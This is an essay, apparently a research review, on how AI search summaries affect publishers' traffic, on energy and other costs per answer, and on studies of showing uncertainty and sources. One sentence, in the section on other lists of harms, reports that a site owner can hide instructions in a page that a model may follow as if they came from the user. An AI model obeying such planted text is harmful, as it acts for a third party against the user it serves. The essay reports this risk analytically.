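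These measures don't include purchases or subscriptions, which publishers care about more, so Google could still be right about those. But a site that keeps 60% of its visits needs each one to be worth two-thirds more to make up for the loss, and Google has not published data showing an increase close to that size.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia is easier to study than most sites because it publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines, and the same article often exists in several languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used both facts to study AI Overviews, which Google introduced in the United States in May 2024, when they weren't yet a default feature in Germany or France. About 40% of visits to the English Wikipedia come from the United States, so if AI Overviews reduce visits, its search traffic should have fallen more than that of the German and French editions.

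They compared about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, from December 2023 to December 2024. Before the launch, the average English article got 4,222 visits a month from search engines, and afterwards it got 3,559. The German versions went from 624 to 557. The English articles therefore kept 84.3% of their visits and the German ones 89.2%, and

0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945

which means that English visits fell by about 5.5% relative to German ones. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. By Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate, the English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

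In the raw figures, English articles lost almost 16% of their search visits, but German articles, which had no AI Overviews, lost almost 11%. The season, chatbots and other changes may all have contributed to the decline in both languages. A simple before-and-after comparison of the English articles would therefore have made Google's summaries look about three times as harmful as this study suggests.

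The estimate of about 5% assumes that English and German traffic would have moved together if Google had not launched the feature. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested this assumption and found that their result holds if the two drifted apart by up to 40% of the largest change before the launch, but a bigger drift could account for the fall. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of language, since a comparison with Japanese articles gives a fall of 16.5%. Xu and colleagues cite this study for a fall of about 15%, but the October 2026 version gives about 5%.

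The effect on readers who saw overviews must also be larger than 5%, because most people who read the English Wikipedia in 2024 never saw one. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits from search fell by about 13%. Some of the loss probably came from other countries, since Google extended the feature to many of them later that year. The figures also date from the early months of AI Overviews, which now appear far more often.

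More recent figures are harder to attribute to a cause. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that page views by people had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it named generative AI and social media as likely reasons. It noticed the fall only after improving its bot detection, because bots posing as readers had inflated the earlier numbers.

It isn't clear that fewer readers have meant fewer editors. A study by Lyu and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that after ChatGPT's release, popular new Wikipedia articles lost more readers if their text was similar to what ChatGPT writes, but it found weaker evidence that editing fell. An older natural experiment gives more reason to worry. When mainland China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, editors living elsewhere could still contribute, but Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that their contributions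 fell by about 43%. The block suddenly removed a large part of the audience and many fellow editors, so a 5% loss of search visits would presumably reduce editing much less.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow has been losing questions and answers, which are more basic to the site than visits. People who would have posted a programming question there can ask a chatbot instead, and then neither the question nor the answer appears on the web. The site's ban on machine-written answers can't prevent this, because the exchange takes place elsewhere.

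The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT. To account for this, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites.

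Del Rio-Chanona's group found that experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and that the quality of posts, judged by users' votes, stayed about the same. The missing posts were therefore not mostly beginners' questions that others had already answered, which would have mattered less. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found fewer visits and questions in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), but in their data most of the people who left were newer users. On either finding, newcomers are leaving or posting less, so the sites will have fewer experts later.

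Burtch and colleagues found no drop in programmers' activity on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. AI Overviews may have helped Reddit. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe, found more comments and commenters in communities exposed to the overviews. These results may not apply to other sites, because Google cites Reddit often and has a data-sharing agreement with it.

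Critics and economists warn of a feedback loop in which answers take away readers, people stop writing, and the answers get worse. AI Overviews provide good evidence only for the first step. Stack Overflow provides some evidence for the second, although the cause there was chatbots that answered from memory. Nobody has yet measured how much worse this makes the answers.

### Blocking and opting out

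Any site can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a text file called robots.txt. Compliance was originally voluntary, but the EU's AI Act now requires companies to respect such requests when they gather text for training. Blocking crawlers saves sites money on servers. TollBit's chief executive told Communications of the ACM that Google might crawl a publisher's articles 1,000 times a day, while AI applications might load the same articles tens of thousands of times.

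A site that blocks a chatbot company loses few visitors, since chatbots send so few. But until mid-2026, a publisher could keep a page out of Google's AI Overviews only by using controls that also removed the page from ordinary search results or stripped out its preview text. Few sites could risk that when most of their visitors came from Google.

On June 3, 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. Google must also attribute the content it does use with clear links, and let publishers refuse to have their content used to fine-tune models. Google has nine months to comply, until March 2027. It must also give publishers data on how people engage with their material in AI results, according to the British Copyright Council. The CMA says a second order that month requires Google to rank results fairly, including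 in AI Overviews.

Google announced that it would offer the opt-out worldwide after testing it on some British sites. Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out* reports that the company promised opting out would not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search. Small sites can use the opt-out as easily as large ones.

Opting out of AI Overviews may not help a site. The typical overview in the study by Xu and colleagues cited eight pages. If one of those sites opts out, Google can write much the same overview from the other seven, and the site that left loses its citation without getting its readers back. Opting out brings back clicks only if so many sites do it that Google stops showing an overview for that query. A site can gain by leaving alone if it has information that nobody else has, such as a local paper's report on a council meeting, but only until another site rewrites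 the story.

Stronach, in *Study*, reports that Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who co-founded the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, objected that the British order gives publishers no way to get paid. The CMA says it may bring forward measures on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. Some publishers are giving up the new right by signing new deals with Google under which they can't opt out of AI indexing, Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*.

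### The EU and US cases

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out of its summaries, DW reports. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", according to Fortune.

In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's opt-out from AI search summaries and what would influence their decision, with replies due by August 28. According to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the answers could determine the outcome of the case, and Google could face a large fine if the offer proves inadequate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, describes both of the publishers' options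 as unattractive, since leaving the summaries means losing visibility in the part of the page people see first.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed two antitrust suits by publishers against Google on September 30, 2026. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, had accused Google of using its power over search to get content for AI without paying for it. Mehta wrote that the antitrust claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

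Chegg and Penske Media had argued that Google made search traffic conditional on supplying content for its AI, and that it tied separate products together. 久遠 (2026) reports in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* that the judge found they had not shown an agreement or separate products, and had defined the market too vaguely to support a claim of attempted monopoly. He didn't rule on their state-law claims. Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* that the judge saw the publishers as having only an "expectation" of traffic. The open web did rest on that expectation, which gives publishers little they can enforce.

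The ruling doesn't decide whether using the sites' text infringes copyright. Agarwal and Sen point out that copyright claims also depend partly on whether a new use replaces the original in the market, so evidence of lost clicks may matter more for those claims than it did in these cases.

### Who gets paid

Publishers can earn money by licensing their content to AI companies. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, is worth an estimated $250 million over five years. By 2025 OpenAI had also signed deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Atlantic and others, and the New York Times had licensed its content to Amazon while suing OpenAI. But licensing fees don't replace the other benefits of a visit, such as a direct relationship with a reader who might subscribe. A publisher can also become dependent on the company that took its traffic.

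Small sites are largely left out of licensing deals. Sadeddine and colleagues call it inconceivable, for now, that every blog and small newspaper could negotiate with every large AI company. Xu and colleagues counted 7,479 different sites cited in AI Overviews over 40 days, and more than half of them appeared only once. The 100 most-cited sites received 57% of the citations, so a company could license most of what it cites with 100 contracts and ignore the more than 7,300 other sites.

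AI companies could pay these sites automatically for each use, as streaming services pay musicians royalties, without a contract for each site. But unlike a streaming service, which knows which song it played, an AI company may not know which page an answer came from. If the model generated the answer from its training and picked a matching page afterwards, a fee for each citation would go to that page's owner, who may have copied the information from the person who found it.

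## What does it cost to answer queries this way?

Publishers' lost income is only one of the harms of AI search. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* also counts the electricity and water that the machines use, the low pay of people who label data, and the text that developers take without asking. Shah and Bender ask whether help with finding a half-remembered film title merits the environmental and social impact of building a chatbot. They don't estimate the impact per answer. To judge whether the answers are worth it, we need to know how much more impact an answer has than a list of links, and who bears the difference.

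### Energy per query

The usual energy figure for a search that returns a list of links comes from Google (2009), which put the average search at 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), about what a 10-watt bulb uses in two minutes. Google published the figure to rebut a claim that a search took half as much energy as boiling a kettle. It includes building the index but not running the user's computer, which Google said used more energy during a search than Google's servers did.

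Servers have improved a great deal since then. *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (2024) assumes that they have become 6.7 times as efficient and that data centers waste a little less power, which lowers the estimate to about 0.04 Wh per search. It also assumes that Google does the same work per search as in 2009, but Google has since added neural networks to its ranking, so the true figure may be higher.

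The best-known claim about machine-written answers is that they cost ten times as much as a search. It goes back to Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), in which Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, gave that ratio for the financial cost of an exchange with a language model. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (De Vries, 2023) applied the ratio to Google's figure of 0.3 Wh per search and got about 3 Wh per exchange. This combines a 2023 cost ratio with a 2009 energy figure, and with 0.04 Wh per search the same ratio gives only 0.4 Wh. De Vries had other support, since an estimate of the servers behind ChatGPT implied at most 2.9 Wh per request and an open model called BLOOM had used about 4 Wh.

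Google's own measurement is much lower. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini chatbot used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods accounted for 0.02 Wh, as did overhead such as cooling. Counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centers, gives 0.10 Wh.

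The group works at Google, which benefits from a low number, but it included more in its count than most outside researchers had. It left out training, data storage, outside networks and users' devices. It also measured only AI computers, so it apparently left out the servers that look up pages for retrieval-augmented answers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar figure for ChatGPT in 2025, an average of 0.34 Wh per query, but didn't explain what it covered. The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* says a search used roughly this much in 2009. The comparison is too favorable to ChatGPT, because a search today probably uses far less.

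| Figure | Wh per query | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Google, 2009 | 0.3 | Servers and building the index | The user's computer |
| Search, *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* | 0.04 | The same, with newer hardware | Any extra work per search since 2009 |
| Model exchange, de Vries, 2023 | about 3 | Ten times the 2009 search | Not measured directly |
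| ChatGPT, Altman, 2025 | 0.34 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini, Elsworth and colleagues, May 2025 | 0.24 | AI computers, idle machines and overhead | Training, storage, networks and devices |

By these figures, a Gemini answer uses about six times as much energy as a list of links. The gap was probably much wider in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold in a year, which puts it at about 8 Wh then. The 3 Wh estimate, though far above 0.24 Wh, may therefore have been too low for Google at the time.

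Google doesn't seem to have published a newer figure per answer. On an investor call in November 2026, Alphabet (2026) said its latest chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, but gave no figure per prompt.

### From one answer to a billion

A billion answers a day at 0.24 Wh each need an average power of

1,000,000,000 × 0.24 Wh / 24 h = 10 megawatts

A billion short answers a day would take about 10 megawatts, which is 1% of the around 1,000 megawatts that the largest AI data centers draw. A billion lists of links a day would take less than 2 megawatts. Judged by the median prompt, AI search uses several times as much electricity as ordinary search, but still not very much.

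The median is a poor guide to total energy use, however. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each of Google's models, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small number of long or inefficient prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort the mean. The median is useful for estimating the energy a typical prompt uses, but the electricity bill covers every prompt, including the long ones.

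A long research task can differ from a typical prompt in three ways. The model runs many times, it reads and writes more on each run, and it sends out many searches. A rough formula is

energy = r × k × 0.24 + s × 0.04

where r is the number of times the model runs, k is how much text it handles per run compared with a median prompt, and s is the number of searches. The values of r, k and s in the table are invented:

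| Task | r | k | s | Wh per task | Megawatts for a billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | 0 | – | 1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Short answer from memory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 10 |
| Short answer after three searches | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 15 |
| Long answer after three searches | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.32 | 55 |
| Research report | 20 | 5 | 50 | 26 | 1,083 |

The searches add little energy use, and most of the increase comes from the model's repeated reading and writing. The formula treats energy as proportional to length, which is only roughly true, and research products may use larger models than the one used for the median prompt.

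Research reports can raise the total substantially even if they are a small share of tasks. If 1% of a billion tasks a day were reports like this and the rest were short answers from memory, the average would be about 0.5 Wh and the power needed would double to 21 megawatts, though the median would still be 0.24 Wh. People seem to be asking for more. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, though a longer question doesn't always need a longer answer.

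### Training

A developer trains a model before anyone uses it, so the training energy per answer depends on how many answers the model later gives. GPT-3 reportedly took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train. That is 1.3 Wh per answer if the model gives a billion answers, about five times the energy of a Gemini prompt, and 0.013 Wh if it gives 100 billion.

De Vries's examples show how widely training's share of the energy can vary. ChatGPT's servers used an estimated 564 megawatt-hours a day in early 2023, so within three days they had used more energy than it took to train GPT-3. BLOOM took 433 megawatt-hours to train, and its developers recorded 230,768 requests over 18 days. That is 1.9 kilowatt-hours of training per request, almost 500 times the energy it took to answer one. Counting training, a little-used model therefore takes a lot of energy per answer, however efficiently it runs.

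Google reported that running models took 60% of its AI energy from 2019 to 2021, with training presumably taking most of the rest. If that split still held, including training would raise the 0.24 Wh to about 0.4 Wh. But the split predates chatbots, and it is unclear how much of a model's training energy to attribute to search when the same model also writes code and emails.

### Water, emissions and electricity bills

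Elsworth and colleagues estimate that a median prompt uses 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use 260,000 liters. The estimate covers water that evaporates in cooling the data center, not water used at power stations.

Other estimates are far higher. The French company Mistral reported 45 milliliters of water for a typical answer from its chatbot, which would be 45 million liters a day for a billion daily answers. According to Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, a 2023 analysis by Ren and colleagues estimated that 10 to 50 ChatGPT queries use half a liter, and Ren later said this was too low by a factor of four. These estimates cover different companies and models and differ in what they count, so Google's figure of five drops doesn't show that they are wrong.

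Where the water comes from can matter more than the average per prompt, since even a small amount is harder to spare in a drought. Alphabet said that at new sites it considers water cooling only if the local supply is healthy, and otherwise cools with air. But Google uses water because it reduces the electricity needed for cooling, so switching to air tends to use more electricity.

The carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt depends on how Google counts the clean energy it buys. Google subtracts that energy, which leaves 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while the local grids that supply its data centers averaged 345 grams. At the grid average, the electricity for a median prompt would account for about 0.08 grams, compared with 0.02 by Google's method. Both amounts are tiny for one person, but the choice of method changes the company's total by a factor of almost four.

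People who live near data centers worry that they will have to pay for the power. Alphabet said that it pays for all the electricity its data centers use and for the direct cost of connecting them to the grid. It also cited a utility's estimate that its agreement in Arkansas will save 738,000 other customers more than $2.1 billion. This addresses much of the concern about connection costs, but heavy demand can also raise the market price of electricity for everyone unless new power plants keep up. Google says it is adding generating capacity for this reason, but its commitments don't bind other AI companies.

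### Money

Cost was one of the main reasons big companies hesitated to put chatbots into search. Reuters reported that Altman put ChatGPT's computing costs at a couple of cents or more per conversation. It also cited Morgan Stanley's estimate that Google's 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 had cost about a fifth of a cent each, and that answering half of them in 50 words would add $6 billion a year. The added cost is about 0.36 cents per answer, so an answered query would cost almost three times as much as an ordinary one. Hennessy's factor of ten may have referred to longer exchanges.

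Google can afford to answer queries this way. Xinhua reports that its search and related products brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At 5 trillion searches a year, that is about five cents of revenue per search.

The cost per answer has also fallen quickly. By late 2024, Google had cut the cost of AI Overview queries by 90% in 18 months while doubling the size of the model, according to Search Engine Journal. Pichai said in Google's *Q4 earnings call* that the unit cost of serving Gemini fell by a further 78% over 2025. He didn't define the unit. If it is a token rather than an answer, longer answers will have offset some of the savings.

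The number of AI answers has also grown. According to Semrush, the share of searches with an AI Overview rose about eightfold between January 2025 and July 2026. If the unit cost kept falling at its 2025 rate for those 18 months, it would end up at about 10% of its starting level. The total cost would then be 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 of the original, a drop of only a fifth, even before counting the growth in searches.

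De Vries warned in 2023 of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. The effect may partly explain this growth, since Google would be unlikely to show so many summaries if each still cost what it did in 2023. But competition with ChatGPT would have pushed Google to show more of them anyway.

AI Mode also brings in less money per query. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* that growth in search revenue slowed for a second straight quarter, and that Google gave the lower revenue per query as one reason. Google may therefore pass more of the cost to users by adding more ads to AI Mode or charging for it.

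### Summaries that nobody asked for

Unlike people who open a chatbot, people who search Google may get a language model's summary without wanting one, and generating it uses the same energy whether or not anyone reads it. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* describes hiding the summaries with a browser extension, but this doesn't necessarily stop Google from generating them.

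Google handles five trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. If 45% of them produce an overview, Google shows about 6 billion overviews a day. At 0.24 Wh each, they would use roughly 62 megawatts, or 3% of Google's average electricity use in 2021. The real figure could be higher because the model first has to read several pages, or lower because an overview is shorter than most chatbot answers and Google may reuse one overview for many identical queries.

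Three percent is modest, but it should bring some benefit. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with Google as the other participants. Google could show a button and write a summary only for people who click it, which would save energy on every other search. It could also skip summaries for people who are just looking for a particular website.

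Developers can reduce the computing resources that the remaining answers need in several ways. Elsworth and colleagues describe training a small model to imitate a large one, activating only the part of a model that a prompt needs, and processing many prompts together so that less chip capacity sits idle. The Stanford group's search system does not generate text, and it runs its model once for each version of a page instead of once for each answer.

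### Underpaid work and unpaid text

Some of the harm falls on people who never use the product. To make models less likely to produce harmful text, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The work includes labeling violent or otherwise disturbing material. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* cites investigations by Billy Perrigo, Karen Hao, Josh Dzieza and other journalists, who found that companies largely outsource this work to poorly paid workers in places such as Kenya.

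This is good evidence that the practice existed, but it dates from 2023 or earlier and doesn't show how common it is now. Nobody seems to have calculated the hours of labeling per answer. Search companies also pay people to rate results and remove illegal material, so a fair comparison would count only the extra work that language models require.

I don't think the labeling is a small burden on workers, even though it would come to a tiny fraction of a second per answer when spread over billions of answers. A worker who spends months reading descriptions of abuse is no better off because the model later becomes popular. Better pay and psychological support would add very little to the price of an answer, so leaving them out is harder to excuse.

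The 2024 paper also objects that developers collect training text without the writers' consent and without credit or payment. Search engines had always copied pages for free too, but they sent readers to those pages. The paper quotes Rich Felkner, who compares AI developers to the fossil fuel industry because both burn up something that took a long time to build. The comparison is only partly right, because copying an article doesn't destroy it. But AI companies could use up people's willingness to write new articles and the trust that lets readers rely on them. If AI companies paid writers, they would take on some of this cost and probably pass it on to their users.

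### The time that answers save

The main benefit to weigh against these costs is the time users save. In the SUV experiment, people using a language model spent 1.8 minutes less on each choice than people using a search engine. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, that is 60 cents, far more than the couple of cents Altman mentioned. A laptop that draws 30 watts uses 0.9 Wh in 1.8 minutes, almost four times as much as a median Gemini prompt. AI search could therefore save energy if people switched off their laptops once they had their answer, but most people will keep using them for something else.

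People don't save this much time on everything they look up. In the British study of political knowledge, the chatbot group finished only about 10% sooner than the search group. No experiment seems to have measured how much time AI Overviews save.

Mistakes also take time to put right. The earlier estimate for the SUV choices was three hours saved for four or five extra mistakes, so people save time overall only if each mistake takes less than about 40 minutes to put right. Buying the wrong car wastes much more time than that, although getting the height of a mountain wrong usually wastes none.

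## What research did the critics call for, and how far has it come?

Users lose less time to a mistake if they catch it early, which depends partly on how the system presents its answers. Shah and Bender thought companies were rushing language models into search before anyone had properly studied questions like this. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* they listed thirteen questions for researchers about what users learn, what society needs, how the software works and what appears on the screen.

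### The thirteen questions

| Group | Question | State of the work in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User learning | What do people need to make sense of a subject with a generative model? | Prototypes and small studies |
| User learning | Which designs help different people keep improving at finding and judging information? | Scarcely studied |
| User learning | How can people learn to recognize synthetic text and put it in context? | Scarcely studied |
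| User learning | How can a system give people enough control and friction? | Prototypes |
| Societal needs | How could search be a public good instead of a source of profit? | A European project, with little known about its use |
| Societal needs | Could shared governance slow the spread of hate and misinformation? | Proposals |
| Technical methods | How can developers detect and reduce bias, or help users to do so? | Many methods, few tests on live systems |
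| Technical methods | What should they do when reducing bias conflicts with relevance? | Many methods, few tests on live systems |
| Technical methods | How can ranking and generation work together? | In wide use, partly answered |
| Interface | How can a summary cover a lot of material and still show its sources and their context? | Partly answered |
| Interface | What encourages people to connect a summary with the passages behind it? | Partly answered |
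| Interface | How can transparency suit the person and the task? | Scarcely studied |
| Interface | How should results show when a page was written or updated? | Scarcely studied |

Shah and Bender proposed different methods for each group of questions. To study learning, researchers would observe how people search in everyday life, hold design sessions with them and run experiments on how they think. For society's needs, the paper recommends value sensitive design, in which designers work out whom a system will affect, including people who never use it, and consult them from the start. It recommends the same approach for the technical questions, along with user studies or randomized trials. For the interface questions, researchers would build working designs and test them in the lab and in ordinary use.

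Research has come furthest on the interface questions, probably because a university lab can test them with a mock-up and a few hundred paid participants, which it can't do for public ownership.

### Two other lists

*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) lists sixteen mechanisms of harm instead of research questions. It groups them under disruption of the information ecosystem, concentration of power, marginalization, decay of innovation and ecological impact. Shah and Bender also worry about many of these mechanisms, such as pollution and the unpaid use of people's work, but they give less attention to the power of a few large companies and to damage inside the search engine itself.

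Search engines learn which pages are useful partly from what people click on. If people read an answer and don't click on anything, the engine loses much of this information and its ranking may get worse, which would leave the model with worse pages to write from. This could happen even if every answer were correct. Mitra and colleagues also warn that a site owner can hide instructions in a page, which a model may follow as if they came from the user.

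In July 2024, 44 experts from universities, industry and government met in Washington to plan the field's next ten years. Their report, *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024), repeats all sixteen mechanisms but develops research plans for only two. One is the "game of telephone", in which a model distorts the content of pages when passing it on. The other is persuasion, in which a system changes people's opinions, perhaps without anyone intending it. Yet the chapter on personalization recommends building recommender systems that persuade people to choose particular items and explain how the user would benefit. A company that earns money from the choice has a reason to persuade users whether or not they benefit.

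Sadeddine and colleagues sorted fifteen challenges by who faces them: four each for people who create content, people who use the models and companies that provide them, and three for society as a whole. For each challenge they discuss ways to reduce the harm, including legal ones, which Shah and Bender hardly cover. For example, European law lets people have their personal data corrected or withdrawn, but a model may keep repeating a phone number after its owner has removed it from the web. A user who compiles a cookbook from a model's answers may not be able to stop someone else from selling copies, because American courts grant copyright only for human work.

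The critics see most of these problems as old ones that language models make worse. The only one they consider at least partly new is that AI search could take readers away from the sources it relies on, and so remove the incentive to write them.

### Marking the doubtful parts

An answer can contain nine correct claims and one false one, so a warning at the bottom that AI makes mistakes is of little use. Several groups have tried marking the doubtful passages instead, but the results depend heavily on whether they mark the right ones.

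The most encouraging result comes from the second SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3 to compare vehicles. On the comparison where the tool tended to err, 26% of those who saw plain text chose correctly. That rose to 53% when the tool showed low-confidence figures in red, and to 58% when it also showed high-confidence figures in green. The colors worked by getting people to ask again. Among people who typed the whole comparison into their first query, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the previous task, compared with 15 of 31 on the task where the tool tended to err.

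The tool marked a figure red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. But the researchers made the red marks coincide with the errors by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. The experiment therefore shows what accurate marks can do, and even with these, more than 40% of the participants chose wrongly.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested marks as current models actually produce them. They gave 192 American graduates eight hard medical questions with answers written in advance, four right and four wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no marks. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded according to how uncertain the model was. If a word consists of k pieces to which the model gave probabilities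 p₁ to pₖ, its uncertainty was

1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

For example, a word in three pieces with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets 1 − 0.36^(1/3), or about 0.29.

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without marks. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both wrong and right answers, so the shading didn't help people tell them apart. When each reasoning step had a score, people opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without marks, and searched the web less. None of the designs made a significant difference to accuracy, which was between 62% and 66%.

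These experiments probably got different results because their marks differed in quality. The medical study used the model's own estimates, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. A word can also get a low probability just because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking whole passages, warns that people may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. Some other methods ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement, but the paper notes that they find almost no uncertainty if the model repeats the same false claim every time.

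Making people more suspicious of everything isn't a solution either. Sadeddine and colleagues cite a randomized study in which ChatGPT reasoned better about complex medical cases on its own than doctors did with its help. They suggest the doctors may have distrusted it when it was right.

Even if the marks were perfect, people wouldn't check everything. Participants who tried the prototype in *U-Lens* (2026) usually turned to a web search for doubtful names, dates and numbers, but some didn't check a doubtful point if it didn't affect their understanding of the rest. They wanted the system to put the passages most worth checking first. That seems sensible, though the system would have to identify which mistakes would matter to the user as well as which are likely.

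### Putting the sources in front

Sources can improve people's judgment even when most people don't open them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans hard factual questions with prepared answers. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

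The first two columns of figures show how often participants ended up with the right answer. The last two combine those rates, first for the experiment, where half the system's answers were wrong, and then for a system that is wrong 9% of the time, as AI Overviews was in Oumi's February test.

| Shown with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | AI wrong half the time | AI wrong 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
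| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.7% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.8% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If a system is wrong half the time, showing links without an explanation works best. If it is wrong 9% of the time, showing links and an explanation is better, because people lose more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. The two designs work equally well when about 43% of the answers are wrong. This is only a rough guide, because the study used questions that most people get wrong, and people might trust a more reliable system differently.

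Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Getting people to click is only part of the problem, because most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the pages were generally accurate.

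This result and Li and Aral's finding that invented links raise trust as much as real ones can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Links help readers correct a mistake only if they lead to a good page, as they did here, whereas invented links only make an answer seem reliable.

Some wrong answers also came with explanations that contradicted them. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is just under half. Participants still got only 30% of such questions right, compared with 17% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that the interface could point out such contradictions, which a program could sometimes find without looking anything up.

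*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four ways of showing sources with 394 people: in a list that opened on request, in cards that appeared under the cursor, at the foot of the answer, and in a sidebar next to the text. People moved the cursor over more visible sources much more often, but they rarely clicked in any design. Visible sources reduced what people learned at first, but increased it as they used more sources. The sidebar also changed how much people agreed with the views they were reading about. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) likewise reports that the visibility and density of sources affect how people search and use evidence.

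Showing people the relevant passages from a source may be the best way to help them check an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages picked out of it by an ordinary word-matching program, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They judged about as well with the passages as with the full document, but faster. They were also fast with the explanations, but relied on them too much and made more mistakes. This supports Shah and Bender's view that a model works better as a way to find text than as a source of it. Adding a second model to explain the first one's answer could therefore lead to more mistakes.

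### Friction and learning

Shah and Bender also wanted to know how to get people to make a little useful effort when they search. Designers have begun to build this in, but they have much less evidence that it works. In *VArify* (2026), a prototype for food scientists, users see a graph of the retrieved evidence before they can reveal the answer. One participant examined the graph first, as the designers had hoped. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button that revealed the answer. The tool also provides a model-written summary of the evidence, which may leave things out, so readers who trust it could check only what it includes.

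People also differ in how much friction they will tolerate. *Drag or Traction* (2026) describes a tool for designers that deliberately gives unfinished suggestions. Some users found this "liberating" and "like a game", while others found it tiresome. Letting people switch friction off would avoid annoying them, but those who need it most might be the first to do so. Even the users who liked the tool were using it to come up with ideas, and an unfinished suggestion can help with that in a way it can't for someone who just wants a phone number.

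We know even less about whether people get better or worse at judging information over the years. Allan and colleagues called for an accepted way to measure this, and worried that people would retain less of what a machine can summarize for them. Sadeddine and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which people who had used a model and then lost access to it did worse on their own than people who had never had it. Neither study was about search, but researchers could apply the same design to it by letting people use AI search for several months, then taking it away and testing how well they find and judge sources.

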